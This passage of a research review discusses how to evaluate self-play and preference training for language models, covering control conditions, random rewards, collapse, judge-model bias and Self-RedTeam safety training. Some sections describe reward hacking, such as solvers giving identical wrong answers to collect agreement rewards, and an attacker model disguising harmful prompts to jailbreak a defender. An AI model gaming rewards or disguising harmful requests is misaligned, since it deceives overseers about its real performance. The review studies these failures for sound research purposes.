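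### Self-play on models that differ more widely

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids training by running self-play while the model solves a problem. For each programming problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests without being given a correct solution, and every program runs on every test. The procedure replaces programs that fail all the tests and rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that none pass. It then repairs programs that fail a test most others pass, and replaces tests that every program passes or none does. After up to five rounds, it picks the program that passes the most tests, breaking ties by checking which programs give the same outputs on further inputs.

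Because nothing needs retraining, Hu and colleagues could include far larger models than most self-play studies do. The table gives average accuracy on four coding benchmarks. The baseline picks the best of 16 programs using tests the model wrote itself.

| Model | Best of 16 (%) | CoSPlay (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | 32.3 | 42.3 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B) | 30.8 | 41.3 | 10.5 |
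| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 65.7 | 68.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.8 | 55.3 | 1.5 |
| Absolute-Zero-7B | 24.0 | 30.2 | 6.2 |
| AceCoder-Rule-7B | 29.0 | 39.5 | 10.5 |
| AceCoder-RM-7B | 29.3 | 40.5 | 11.2 |

All seven models improved on average, but not on every benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 39.3% to 50.0% on CodeForces, the hardest of the four benchmarks, and fell from 82.7% to 80.0% on LiveCodeBench. Gemini fell by 2 points on LiveBench, and Absolute-Zero-7B fell slightly on CodeForces. Each of these scores comes from three samples of 50 problems, so losses this small could be due to chance.

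Hu and colleagues suggest that the method helps most when the model is neither too weak nor very strong for the benchmark. If the model is too weak, most of its tests are wrong, so passing them is little evidence that a program is correct. If it is very strong, few programs need repair, and rewriting them mainly adds random variation. The results fit this explanation, but Hu and colleagues proposed it after seeing them.

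Some of the gain also comes from extra compute. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, CoSPlay scored 45.0%, compared with 36.8% for the best of 16 sampled programs and 40.5% for the best of 128.

In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained each of their base models with self-play. Their creator writes planning problems, such as how to allocate production between factories, and their solver turns each description into equations and code that optimisation software can check. The average score over six benchmarks rose by 25.4 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, 67.0 for Qwen3.5-4B, 25.5 for Granite-4.1-8B and 15.6 for Gemma-4-31B. These results are better evidence of generality than most self-play papers offer, because they cover models from three developers and a wide range of sizes. But on ComplexLP, one of the harder benchmarks, the gains ranged from 43.3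 points for Qwen3-8B-Base to 0.9 for Granite.

The 67-point gain probably overstates how much Qwen3.5-4B learned. Its score rose from 13.8% to 80.8%, almost level with the larger Qwen model, so many of its early failures may have been unusable output rather than poor reasoning. As with Li's 3B results, the low starting score needs checking before anyone credits the method with the whole gain.

### Choosing models as a sample

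Most papers use whichever base models are popular or convenient. If the claim is about models in general, the tested models are a sample, and researchers should first define the population they are sampling from, such as open instruction-tuned models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, released since 2025.

The sample should include models from several developers, because models from one developer share training data and tendencies. Some families should be tested at two or more sizes, since comparing a small Llama with a large Qwen mixes the effects of size and family. The models should also differ in their earlier training, because a model that has already had a lot of preference training may have less to gain.

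Counting model names can overstate how varied the tested models are. The last three models in the CoSPlay table are all fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, just as Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Models that share a base are useful for studying the effect of earlier training, but they are closer to one family than to three independent tests. Researchers should also choose the models before training and report results for all of them, including any on which training broke down.

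Each model also needs the same amount of tuning, even if the best settings differ. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tested a version of DPO that also uses numerical ratings, and varied the setting that controls how much weight training gives them. On the same Zephyr-7B model, the AlpacaEval win rate was 15.1% before training and between 2.4% and 23.5% after it, depending on the setting. The experiments also suggested that the best value depends on model size, so a setting tuned on one model can make the method appear to fail on another.

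*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) used a fairer procedure. It tuned DPO, SimPO and its own method separately at each of four model sizes, from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and chose the settings on a validation set. Li used fixed settings throughout, which may have affected SimPO in particular. SimPO requires the winning response to lead by a margin, which Li set to 5 times $\beta$, while the other paper's search started from 1.2 times $\beta$.

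Fixed settings are still appropriate for testing a different claim, that a method works "out of the box". That test should use the published defaults on every model. A paper should state which of the two claims it is testing.

### The average gain and the gain on the next model

Suppose a researcher tests a method on five unrelated models and finds gains of 8, 5, 2, 1 and −1 points. These invented figures have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 3.5. Two different intervals follow from them. With $\bar{g}$ for the mean gain, $s$ for the standard deviation, $k$ for the number of models and $t$ for the usual multiplier for small samples (2.78 with five models), they are

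$$\text{average gain: } \bar{g} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad \text{gain on one new model: } \bar{g} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$$

The 95% interval for the average gain runs from about −1.4 to 7.4, so the data are compatible with no average gain. The second formula gives the prediction interval, a range likely to contain the gain on one new model. It runs from about −7.8 to 13.8, so a sixth model might easily lose several points.

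Testing more models narrows the interval for the average gain much faster than the prediction interval for a new model. With 20 models and the same mean and standard deviation, the average gain would lie between 1.3 and 4.7, so the method clearly helps on average. The prediction interval would still run from −4.6 to 10.6, because the gain varies from model to model. If the gains followed a bell curve with this mean and spread, the method would make about one new model in five worse.

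Repeated runs on each model show how much of that spread comes from true differences between models. If chance variation within each model has a standard deviation of 2 points, it accounts for 4 of the 12.5 units of variance in the example. The true differences would then have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points rather than 3.5.

The CoSPlay results provide real data for the same calculation. The seven gains average 7.5 points, with an interval of 3.7 to 11.3 for the average and a prediction interval of −3.2 to 18.2. Every model improved, but a loss on an eighth model would not be surprising. Averaging the three relatives of Qwen2.5-Coder into one result widens the prediction interval to between −6.6 and 20.1.

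The formula works badly when one result is far from the rest. For the four models that Jiang and colleagues trained, it gives a prediction interval of −48 to 115 points, although no score can rise by more than 100. With so few models and an outlier among them, listing the four gains is more informative.

### Applying the results to the strongest models of 2026

Almost all the trained models in this literature have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest here has 31 billion. Most of the strongest models of 2026 are closed, so only their developers can fully test a self-play method on them, and everyone else has to extrapolate from models they can train.

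Gains in percentage points often shrink as models improve, partly because better models have fewer errors left to remove. In Li's strict results, DPO added 17.9 points at 1.5B and only 8.0 at 7B, but it removed a slightly larger share of the errors at 7B (33%, compared with 26% at 1.5B). CoSPlay's decline is harder to explain this way, because it removed about 15% of Seed-Coder's errors but only 7% of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

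Gains from other methods held up or increased with model size, at least over a short range. Yu and colleagues report that three rounds of their self-training method added 3.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 5.3 to the 7B version. Further rounds added little or did harm at both sizes. *CoScale-RL* (2026) reports consistent gains on models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families, but its method collects more solutions to each training problem and does not use self-play.

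Whether a method helps may carry over more reliably than how it ranks against others. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested changes to model architecture at 1.2 billion parameters, then again at 3 billion. All seven changes that had seemed helpful still were, and both clear failures failed again. The ranking of the seven did not carry over (rank correlation −0.27), although seven single runs are too few to estimate the correlation well. The study also tested architecture changes rather than alignment methods. In Li's strict results, even the direction of SimPO's effect did not carry over, as it lowered the 3B model's score and raised the 7B model's.

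The strongest models differ from small open ones in more than size. They have already had extensive preference training and reinforcement learning, so a new method has to improve on the results of that training. Self-play also needs a source of feedback that can still distinguish their better responses from their worse ones. PairRM could do this for a 7B Mistral model, but it may be of little use for a model whose worst response is better than anything in PairRM's training data. However, a strong model may be better at judging its own responses, as the largest Gemma model seemed to be on the logic puzzles.

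Small-model results are most useful for choosing which methods to try on a large model and for disproving claims that a method works on every model. They give little basis for predicting how much the largest models will gain. A steady trend across several sizes in several model families would make that prediction more credible, if the tests are hard enough for the largest models to show improvement. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's 10.7-point gain on CodeForces would not have shown up on a benchmark where it already scored near the maximum.

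## Control conditions: matched baselines and meaningless rewards

A self-play method can raise the scores of many base models for reasons unrelated to self-play. A round of self-play also gives a model extra training, prompts and reward-model scoring, any of which might help on its own. A control condition is a comparison run that keeps these extras but leaves out the feature under test. If the model gains just as much without the feature, something else caused the gain.

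### Controls for a self-play method

| Control | Explanation it rules out if the method clearly beats it |
|---|---|
| Equal further training on the original prompts | More training of any kind would have helped |
| The same number of new human prompts | Any fresh prompts would have helped |
| Rewriting prompts chosen at random | Rewriting helps, but the rule for choosing prompts does not |
| A frozen creator | Generated prompts help, but the creator need not adapt to the solver |
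| Equal reward-model calls | More scoring produced better training pairs |
| The best prompt format for the comparison model | The model already had the ability and only needed a different instruction |
| Random rewards | Training helps whatever the feedback |

The choice of control can change the conclusion, as when eva's 8.5-point gain on Arena-Hard shrank to 0.3 points against new human prompts.

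To freeze a creator that learns, researchers keep using the version from before the first round. In eva, only the selection of prompts depends on the solver's progress, so the equivalent control would use the first checkpoint's scores to select prompts in every round.

Reward-model calls are easy to overlook when matching a baseline. In a round with 10,000 prompts, eva scores six responses to each prompt to measure informativeness, then six to each prompt in the new training set, for a total of about 120,000 responses. An ordinary DPO round scores 60,000. A matched baseline could use the other 60,000 calls to score twelve responses per prompt instead of six. If rewards follow a bell curve, this increases the average gap between the best and worst response from 2.5 to 3.3 standard deviations, which gives DPO clearer preference pairs without rewriting any prompts.

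Prompt format can matter as much as training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4% improvement for the same Qwen model from a prompt unrelated to the task. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which requires no training. Researchers should use development prompts to choose the best format separately for the trained model and the comparison model.

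### Training on random rewards

Shao and colleagues tested whether the feedback itself matters by training models on mathematics problems and changing only the rule for giving rewards. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 under each rule, from a starting score of 49.4%.

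| Reward | A response earns it if | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its answer matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Its answer matches the untrained model's most common one in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Its answer matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts some answer, right or wrong, in the expected box | 13.8 |

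Without the random-reward run, a researcher would probably have credited all 29.1 points to learning from correct answers. The run with correct rewards gained only 7.7 points more than the random-reward run. This difference may understate the value of correct rewards, because the two runs may have improved in different ways.

The effect did not carry over to other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Majority-vote and single-example training also worked on Qwen models but often failed on the other families.

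Random rewards also helped less on new problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other four rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Explanations for the gains

GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$ of its group:

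$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Training makes a response more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if $A_i$ is negative. With random rewards, $A_i$ averages zero for both good and bad responses, so the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the improvement.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain from random rewards to a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code.

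Shao and colleagues trace this shift to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move during training on one batch of responses. The limits are typically 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. When a token's probability is above the upper limit, only updates that lower it count, and when it is below the lower limit, only updates that raise it count. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Clipping can therefore block only the updates that lower its probability, so tokens that were already likely become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, training with random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

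The model's use of code can't explain the whole gain. If every answer had contained code and been right 60.9% of the time, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of the observed gain. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any response that contained Python, format rewards no longer produced a gain, but incorrect rewards still produced their full gain on MATH-500. With correct rewards, the use of code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that it learned something more from correct answers.

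Contamination is the second explanation. Completion tests had already shown that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised many MATH-500 problems, and Yan and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside the model. They copied internal activations from the version trained on meaningless rewards into the original model, one layer at a time, and found that layers 18 to 20 were critical for recovering the newly correct answers. They could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular units in those layers, but they found no such pattern in Llama.

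This is good evidence that these layers help produce the new answers, but weaker evidence that the answers come from memory. Yan and colleagues treated every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, so their sample could include questions the model had learned to solve. On LiveMathBench, which the model cannot have memorised, they found a small gain and attributed it to better formatting and existing ability. Shao and colleagues add that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which memorised answers would not explain.

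The third explanation, from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer mistakes to reinforce. The paper rejects clipping as the cause of the gains.

### Narrow and broad prompt sets

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. In their account, random rewards on a narrow set of prompts keep reinforcing the model's most common kind of answer, which helps if that answer is usually right. On a broad set, the rewards reinforce many different behaviours and gradually erase what the model has learned.

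Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, and separately on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Training on the mathematics problems reproduced the gains. Training on the chat prompts barely improved the score on MATH and lowered it on AMC, another mathematics test.

The experiment changed both the topic and the number of prompts, so it does not establish that breadth caused the difference. Shao and colleagues got their gains with a much larger set of mathematics problems, so repeating a few prompts is evidently not necessary. Training on 100 chat prompts and on 10,000 mathematics problems would separate the two factors.

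Training on a narrow set of prompts is not enough to produce a gain either. When Clay and colleagues trained a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction-following fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed. The GSM8K result is also hard to reconcile with the explanation based on strength, since a model that solves 86% of problems makes few mistakes for random rewards to reinforce. But the training problems may have been harder than GSM8K, in which case the model would have made more mistakes during training.

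### The same responses and rewards for two checkpoints

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the strength explanation more directly. They took two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from slightly later, after 5 billion more tokens of selected, higher-quality data. Each checkpoint wrote responses to newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers attached random rewards to the responses and trained both checkpoints on each set of responses, with 16 runs per combination. The table gives accuracy in percent.

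| Responses from | Checkpoint in training | Before training | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from both sets of responses. If gains depended only on how many wrong answers happened to earn a reward, the two checkpoints should have gained equally from the same responses. With the earlier checkpoint's responses, however, almost all of the later checkpoint's advantage comes from the run that reached 80.0%. That run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. The result with the later checkpoint's responses is more reliable, because no single run accounts for most of the 13.7 points.

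The later checkpoint gained 9.2 points more from its own responses than from the earlier checkpoint's, so the quality of the responses may explain part of the effect. The experiment also can't separate the influence of the later checkpoint's greater accuracy from that of the kind of data it had just seen.

The problems were newly generated, so memorised answers cannot explain these gains, though they may still explain Qwen's gains on MATH-500. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without it no run ever scored above 23%. An instruction naming the task was apparently enough to bring out behaviour that training could strengthen.

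Shao and colleagues had found almost no benefit from random rewards for OLMo2, so the effect can vary within a model family. It also varied between checkpoints. Across 12 from this later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. A random-reward control therefore needs several runs on the same base model as the method under test.

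The three explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different models. For judging a self-play method, which explanation is right matters less than how much the model gains when the feedback contains no information.

### Removing the filter or the correct answers

Random rewards test only one part of a self-play loop. *Survive or Collapse* varied the creator's reward, the solver's reward and the filter that admits new tasks to the training pool. Qwen3-4B-Base played both roles, writing short Python programs as the creator and learning to predict their output as the solver. The filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

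In some runs, the solver earned a reward for giving the true output. In others, it wrote 16 answers, and each earned a reward equal to the share of the 16 that agreed with it. The creator earned more for tasks the solver got wrong, judged by either the true output or the output the creator had claimed. The experiment also used a second task in a tiny programming language whose programs always give a single whole number. The table shows final accuracy in percent. The untrained model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the tiny language.

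| Creator judged by | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 71 | 61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

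On Python, every run with the filter improved and every run without it collapsed. When the reward was agreement among the solver's 16 answers, the solver could earn full reward by giving the same wrong answer all 16 times, and it did so within about 200 steps. Rewarding the true output did not prevent collapse, because the pool filled with programs whose output changed between executions.

*Survive or Collapse* concludes that the filter matters more than the reward. The Python results support this, but the filter checks every program by running it, which brings outside information even into the runs that rewarded only agreement. In the tiny language, where output is never ambiguous, the solver's reward decided whether training without the filter collapsed. The gains there, of 7 to 10 points, could also be chance, because each score on the 150 test items has a standard error of about 4 points.

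In a further experiment, the filter admitted a fixed share of the faulty programs. Accuracy on the Python task was 67.4% under the strict filter, 66.8% with 5% of faulty programs admitted, 65.1% with 20%, and 0.4% with 40%. At 40%, the average over a wider mix of tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed the collapse in Python accuracy.

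The 5% result conflicts with another run, which used the strict filter for 150 steps and then admitted 5%. Its accuracy later fell to 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the strict filter at the same step. A small leak should not do more harm when it starts later, so the conflict may be due to chance variation between runs. *Survive or Collapse* reports no repeated runs and used one base model, so the total collapses are more convincing than the smaller differences. *SeRL* (2025) gives some independent support. Its model became prone to exploiting the reward without a filter that discards very easy and very hard prompts.

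These experiments show what keeps self-play from breaking down, but not that it beats ordinary training, because no run used the same number of human-written tasks or froze the creator.

### Measuring what the generated data can teach

A frozen creator would test the main argument of the position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which is that self-play stalls when each round produces more data but nothing new to learn from it. The paper argues that for self-play to keep producing gains, the creator and the source of feedback must improve along with the solver, the model's capacity must grow, and new information must come in from outside.

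They estimate the learnable information in a set of data from how much easier it becomes to predict during training:

$$\text{learnable information} \approx \sum_i \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(z_i)}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is a token, $P_i$ is the model's prediction when it first reaches that token, and $P_{\text{final}}$ is its prediction after training. A token with a loss of 3 bits at first and 1 bit after training contributes 2 bits. Random text stays hard to predict and trivial text is easy from the start, so both contribute almost nothing.

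In small experiments on coding tasks, stronger creators produced data with more learnable information. For larger solvers, the measured amount of this information first rose and then fell. During self-play, it fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of growing.

This fits the plateaus that many self-play papers report, but Liu and colleagues did not remove any part of the loop or test their three remedies. They acknowledge that the measure is new, not yet widely validated and no substitute for accuracy, since a model can learn patterns that are useless for the task. Comparing an adapting creator with a frozen one on both learnable information and held-out accuracy would show whether learnable information predicts accuracy.

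### Equal preparation before testing

A trained model can also beat its comparison model because it was trained more on the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require any test items to be in the training data. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data because popular benchmarks use that format.

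Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, newer models had seemed to make better use of computing power than older ones, but the researchers found that both followed the same trend after this fine-tuning. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommend making such fine-tuning a default part of benchmarking.

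Applied to self-play, the control would give the base model and the self-play model the same extra fine-tuning. Suppose they score 40% and 52% before it, and 54% and 56% after. The gap would have shrunk from 12 points to 2, which would mean that ordinary fine-tuning can supply 10 points of the self-play model's lead. If the scores afterwards were instead 54% and 65%, self-play would have added something that the extra fine-tuning did not.

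The result depends on the preparation data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the same base model can score substantially differently depending on the reasoning dataset used, and that the training data supplied with MMLU mostly tests reading comprehension instead of general knowledge. Further fine-tuning might also overwrite what the model learned from self-play. It is therefore best to report the gain before and after preparation.

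### How far the results apply to preference training

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, with GRPO as the training algorithm. None of these experiments trained a model on random preferences and then measured its win rate on a chat benchmark.

The clipping explanation does not apply to DPO, which has no clipping rule. Let $m$ be the difference between the two responses' values of $\log \rho$. If a coin toss decides which response is the winner, the expected DPO loss is

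$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(\beta m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

which is smallest at $m = 0$, where the model ranks the pair exactly as the reference model does. On average, random preferences should therefore leave the model where it started. With a limited number of pairs, it can still fit the particular coin tosses, and over several rounds these chance changes could accumulate. SPPO's loss behaves in a similar way, because random win rates average one half and the target change is then zero.

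Memorised answers are also less likely to explain a gain in chat, where most prompts have no single correct answer. A more serious concern is that training may amplify existing behaviour. A chat model can already write longer and more neatly formatted responses, much as Qwen could already write code, and judge models often score such responses higher. Length may therefore be the most useful meaningless reward for chat. Researchers could label the longer response in each pair as the winner and run the same number of DPO rounds. If this reproduced most of a method's gain, the reward model's quality scores would have contributed little.

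Random rewards are also a milder test than the errors of real reward models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checks and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may halt or destroy learning. In one experiment they describe, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Their review leaves out most reward models trained on preferences, but a reward model's bias towards long responses is also an error that a model can learn to trigger.

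The results on filtering are the hardest to transfer because no program can check whether an open-ended request is worth training on. The nearest equivalent in eva is the rule that favours prompts with a wide reward gap. That rule relies on the same reward model that later selects the training pairs, so a bias in the reward model affects both steps.

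## Whether higher preference scores mean safer and more honest models

A gain that persists across matched controls, repeated runs and new base models may still be only a gain in judge models' preference scores. To call it better alignment, researchers also have to show that the preferred responses are safer and more honest.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A vocabulary test can give the same result every time and still be a poor measure of intelligence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or uncertainty estimates. Four of the review's eight recommendations apply directly to alignment claims. Benchmark builders should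 define the quality they want to measure, keep the test from measuring anything else, choose items that represent all of that quality, and argue explicitly that the score supports the claim. The other four concern reused data, contamination, statistics and error analysis.

Papers on open-ended self-play often don't fully follow the first recommendation, because they make broad claims about alignment but measure it narrowly. Inferring better alignment from a win rate requires assuming that the judge's preferences match people's, that the responses people prefer are good for them, and that models that respond well in ordinary chats also tend to be safe and honest elsewhere. The high correlation between judge rankings and Chatbot Arena supports only the first assumption.

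If win rates measured alignment in the broad sense, they would rise and fall with direct measures of safety and accuracy, and would change little when only the style of a response changed.

### What judge models reward

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested both predictions. They first compared the scores of eight leading models on four leaderboards. LiveBench and HELM, whose questions have known correct answers, agreed closely (correlation 0.94), and so did Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena (0.81). But Arena-Hard's correlation was only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. These estimates are very rough because they come from only eight models. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.40, for example, runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

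SOS-Bench combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 test items in all. Judge preferences did not correlate with these measures. The amount and variety of data in supervised fine-tuning best predicted a good score.

To see how judges reach a verdict, Feuer and colleagues then asked four judge models to rate responses on five criteria as well as overall. Across the tested models, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style drives the verdict, because a judge might give a high style rating to any response it already prefers.

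Feuer and colleagues got more direct evidence by editing the best-scoring model's responses in one respect at a time and having GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making the tone sarcastic cut the score by 96%, and compressing the text cut it by 63%. Changing an important fact in every response cut it by only 13%. The edits differed in size, since the sarcasm affected every sentence and the factual edit only one. A stronger judge might also notice more errors. Even so, under this judge a model could become considerably less accurate and make up the lost score with a more agreeable style.

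Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's carefully filtered questions with questions from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models hardly changed. They suspect that the judge rewards much the same things whatever the subject, though the stable ranking could also reflect general ability. If their suspicion is right, a self-play gain that carries over from one chat benchmark to another may be the same stylistic gain measured twice.

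SOS-Bench also has a validity problem, because it counts a model as more honest if it scores better on world knowledge. The rationale is that a model can't tell a truth it doesn't know, but a knowledge test would not detect a model that knows the truth and says something else.

Later work with far more models also found a weak link between preferences and correct answers. Gutierrez and colleagues compared the results of 4,364 models on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning with reward models' rankings of the same models for helpfulness and honesty. One of the reward models was ArmoRM, which eva used in its main experiments. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the ordinary benchmark average had a rank correlation of 0.15 with ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking and 0.20 with its honesty ranking. Both correlations rose to 0.71 when Gutierrez and colleagues used smaller models to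 learn a separate weight for each benchmark question. Some questions therefore do predict what a reward model prefers, but the usual average hides this relationship. The honesty ranking is also based on a model's ratings, because it derives from scores given by GPT-4.

Safety and honesty tests also agree only weakly with one another. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of tests of deception, factual accuracy, cheating on tasks and other aspects of alignment. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce but far too low for one test to stand in for another. Adding a single safety benchmark to a paper's chat results therefore covers only a small part of what "alignment" can mean.

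### Self-play training for safety

Self-play can also train models for safety directly. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both an attacker (the creator) and a defender (the solver). Each round has five steps.

1. The attacker receives a starting prompt, which is harmful in half of cases and harmless in the other half. It rewrites a harmful prompt to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious.
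2. The defender responds to the rewritten prompt.
3. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal.
4. The defender earns a reward for a harmless response, for refusing a harmful prompt and for answering a harmless one. The attacker's reward is the reverse, plus a bonus for keeping the intent of the starting prompt.
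5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

Each role can reason in text that the other does not see. The harmless prompts matter because a defender that received only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues proved a guarantee for an idealised version of this game. The defender can always earn zero by refusing, so its average reward at equilibrium can't be negative. No single prompt can lead to a negative reward either, because the attacker would switch to that prompt. Every response at equilibrium is therefore safe, but only in the sense that the reward model doesn't score it below zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

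The table gives results, in percent, for five instruction-tuned models before and after training with Self-RedTeam. One is a Llama model whose safety training had been removed. HarmBench measures how often disguised harmful prompts succeed. The training prompts came from another dataset, WildJailbreak, so HarmBench tests the models on prompts from a different source. The test of harmless prompts that look suspicious also comes from WildJailbreak.

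| Base model | Harmful responses on HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

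All five models became safer on HarmBench, which is good evidence that the method works on more than one base model, although the models come from only two families, Qwen and Llama. The AlpacaEval win rate rose slightly for the Qwen models and fell by more than three points for both Llama models. A researcher who looked only at AlpacaEval would have concluded that the method barely helps Qwen and harms Llama.

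The abstract's safety improvement of "up to 95%" is a relative figure. It matches the Llama model's results on undisguised harmful requests, where the share of harmful responses fell six percentage points, from 6.3% to 0.3%.

Preference scores and safety diverged more sharply in variants of the method. Liu and colleagues trained the 14B Qwen model with and without self-play, private reasoning and some supervised fine-tuning on the original model's responses.

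| Training of Qwen2.5 14B | Harmful responses on HarmBench (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 8.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 4.6 | 21.0 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 3.1 | 37.7 |
| Fixed attacks with fine-tuning | 8.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play with fine-tuning | 6.4 | 38.1 |

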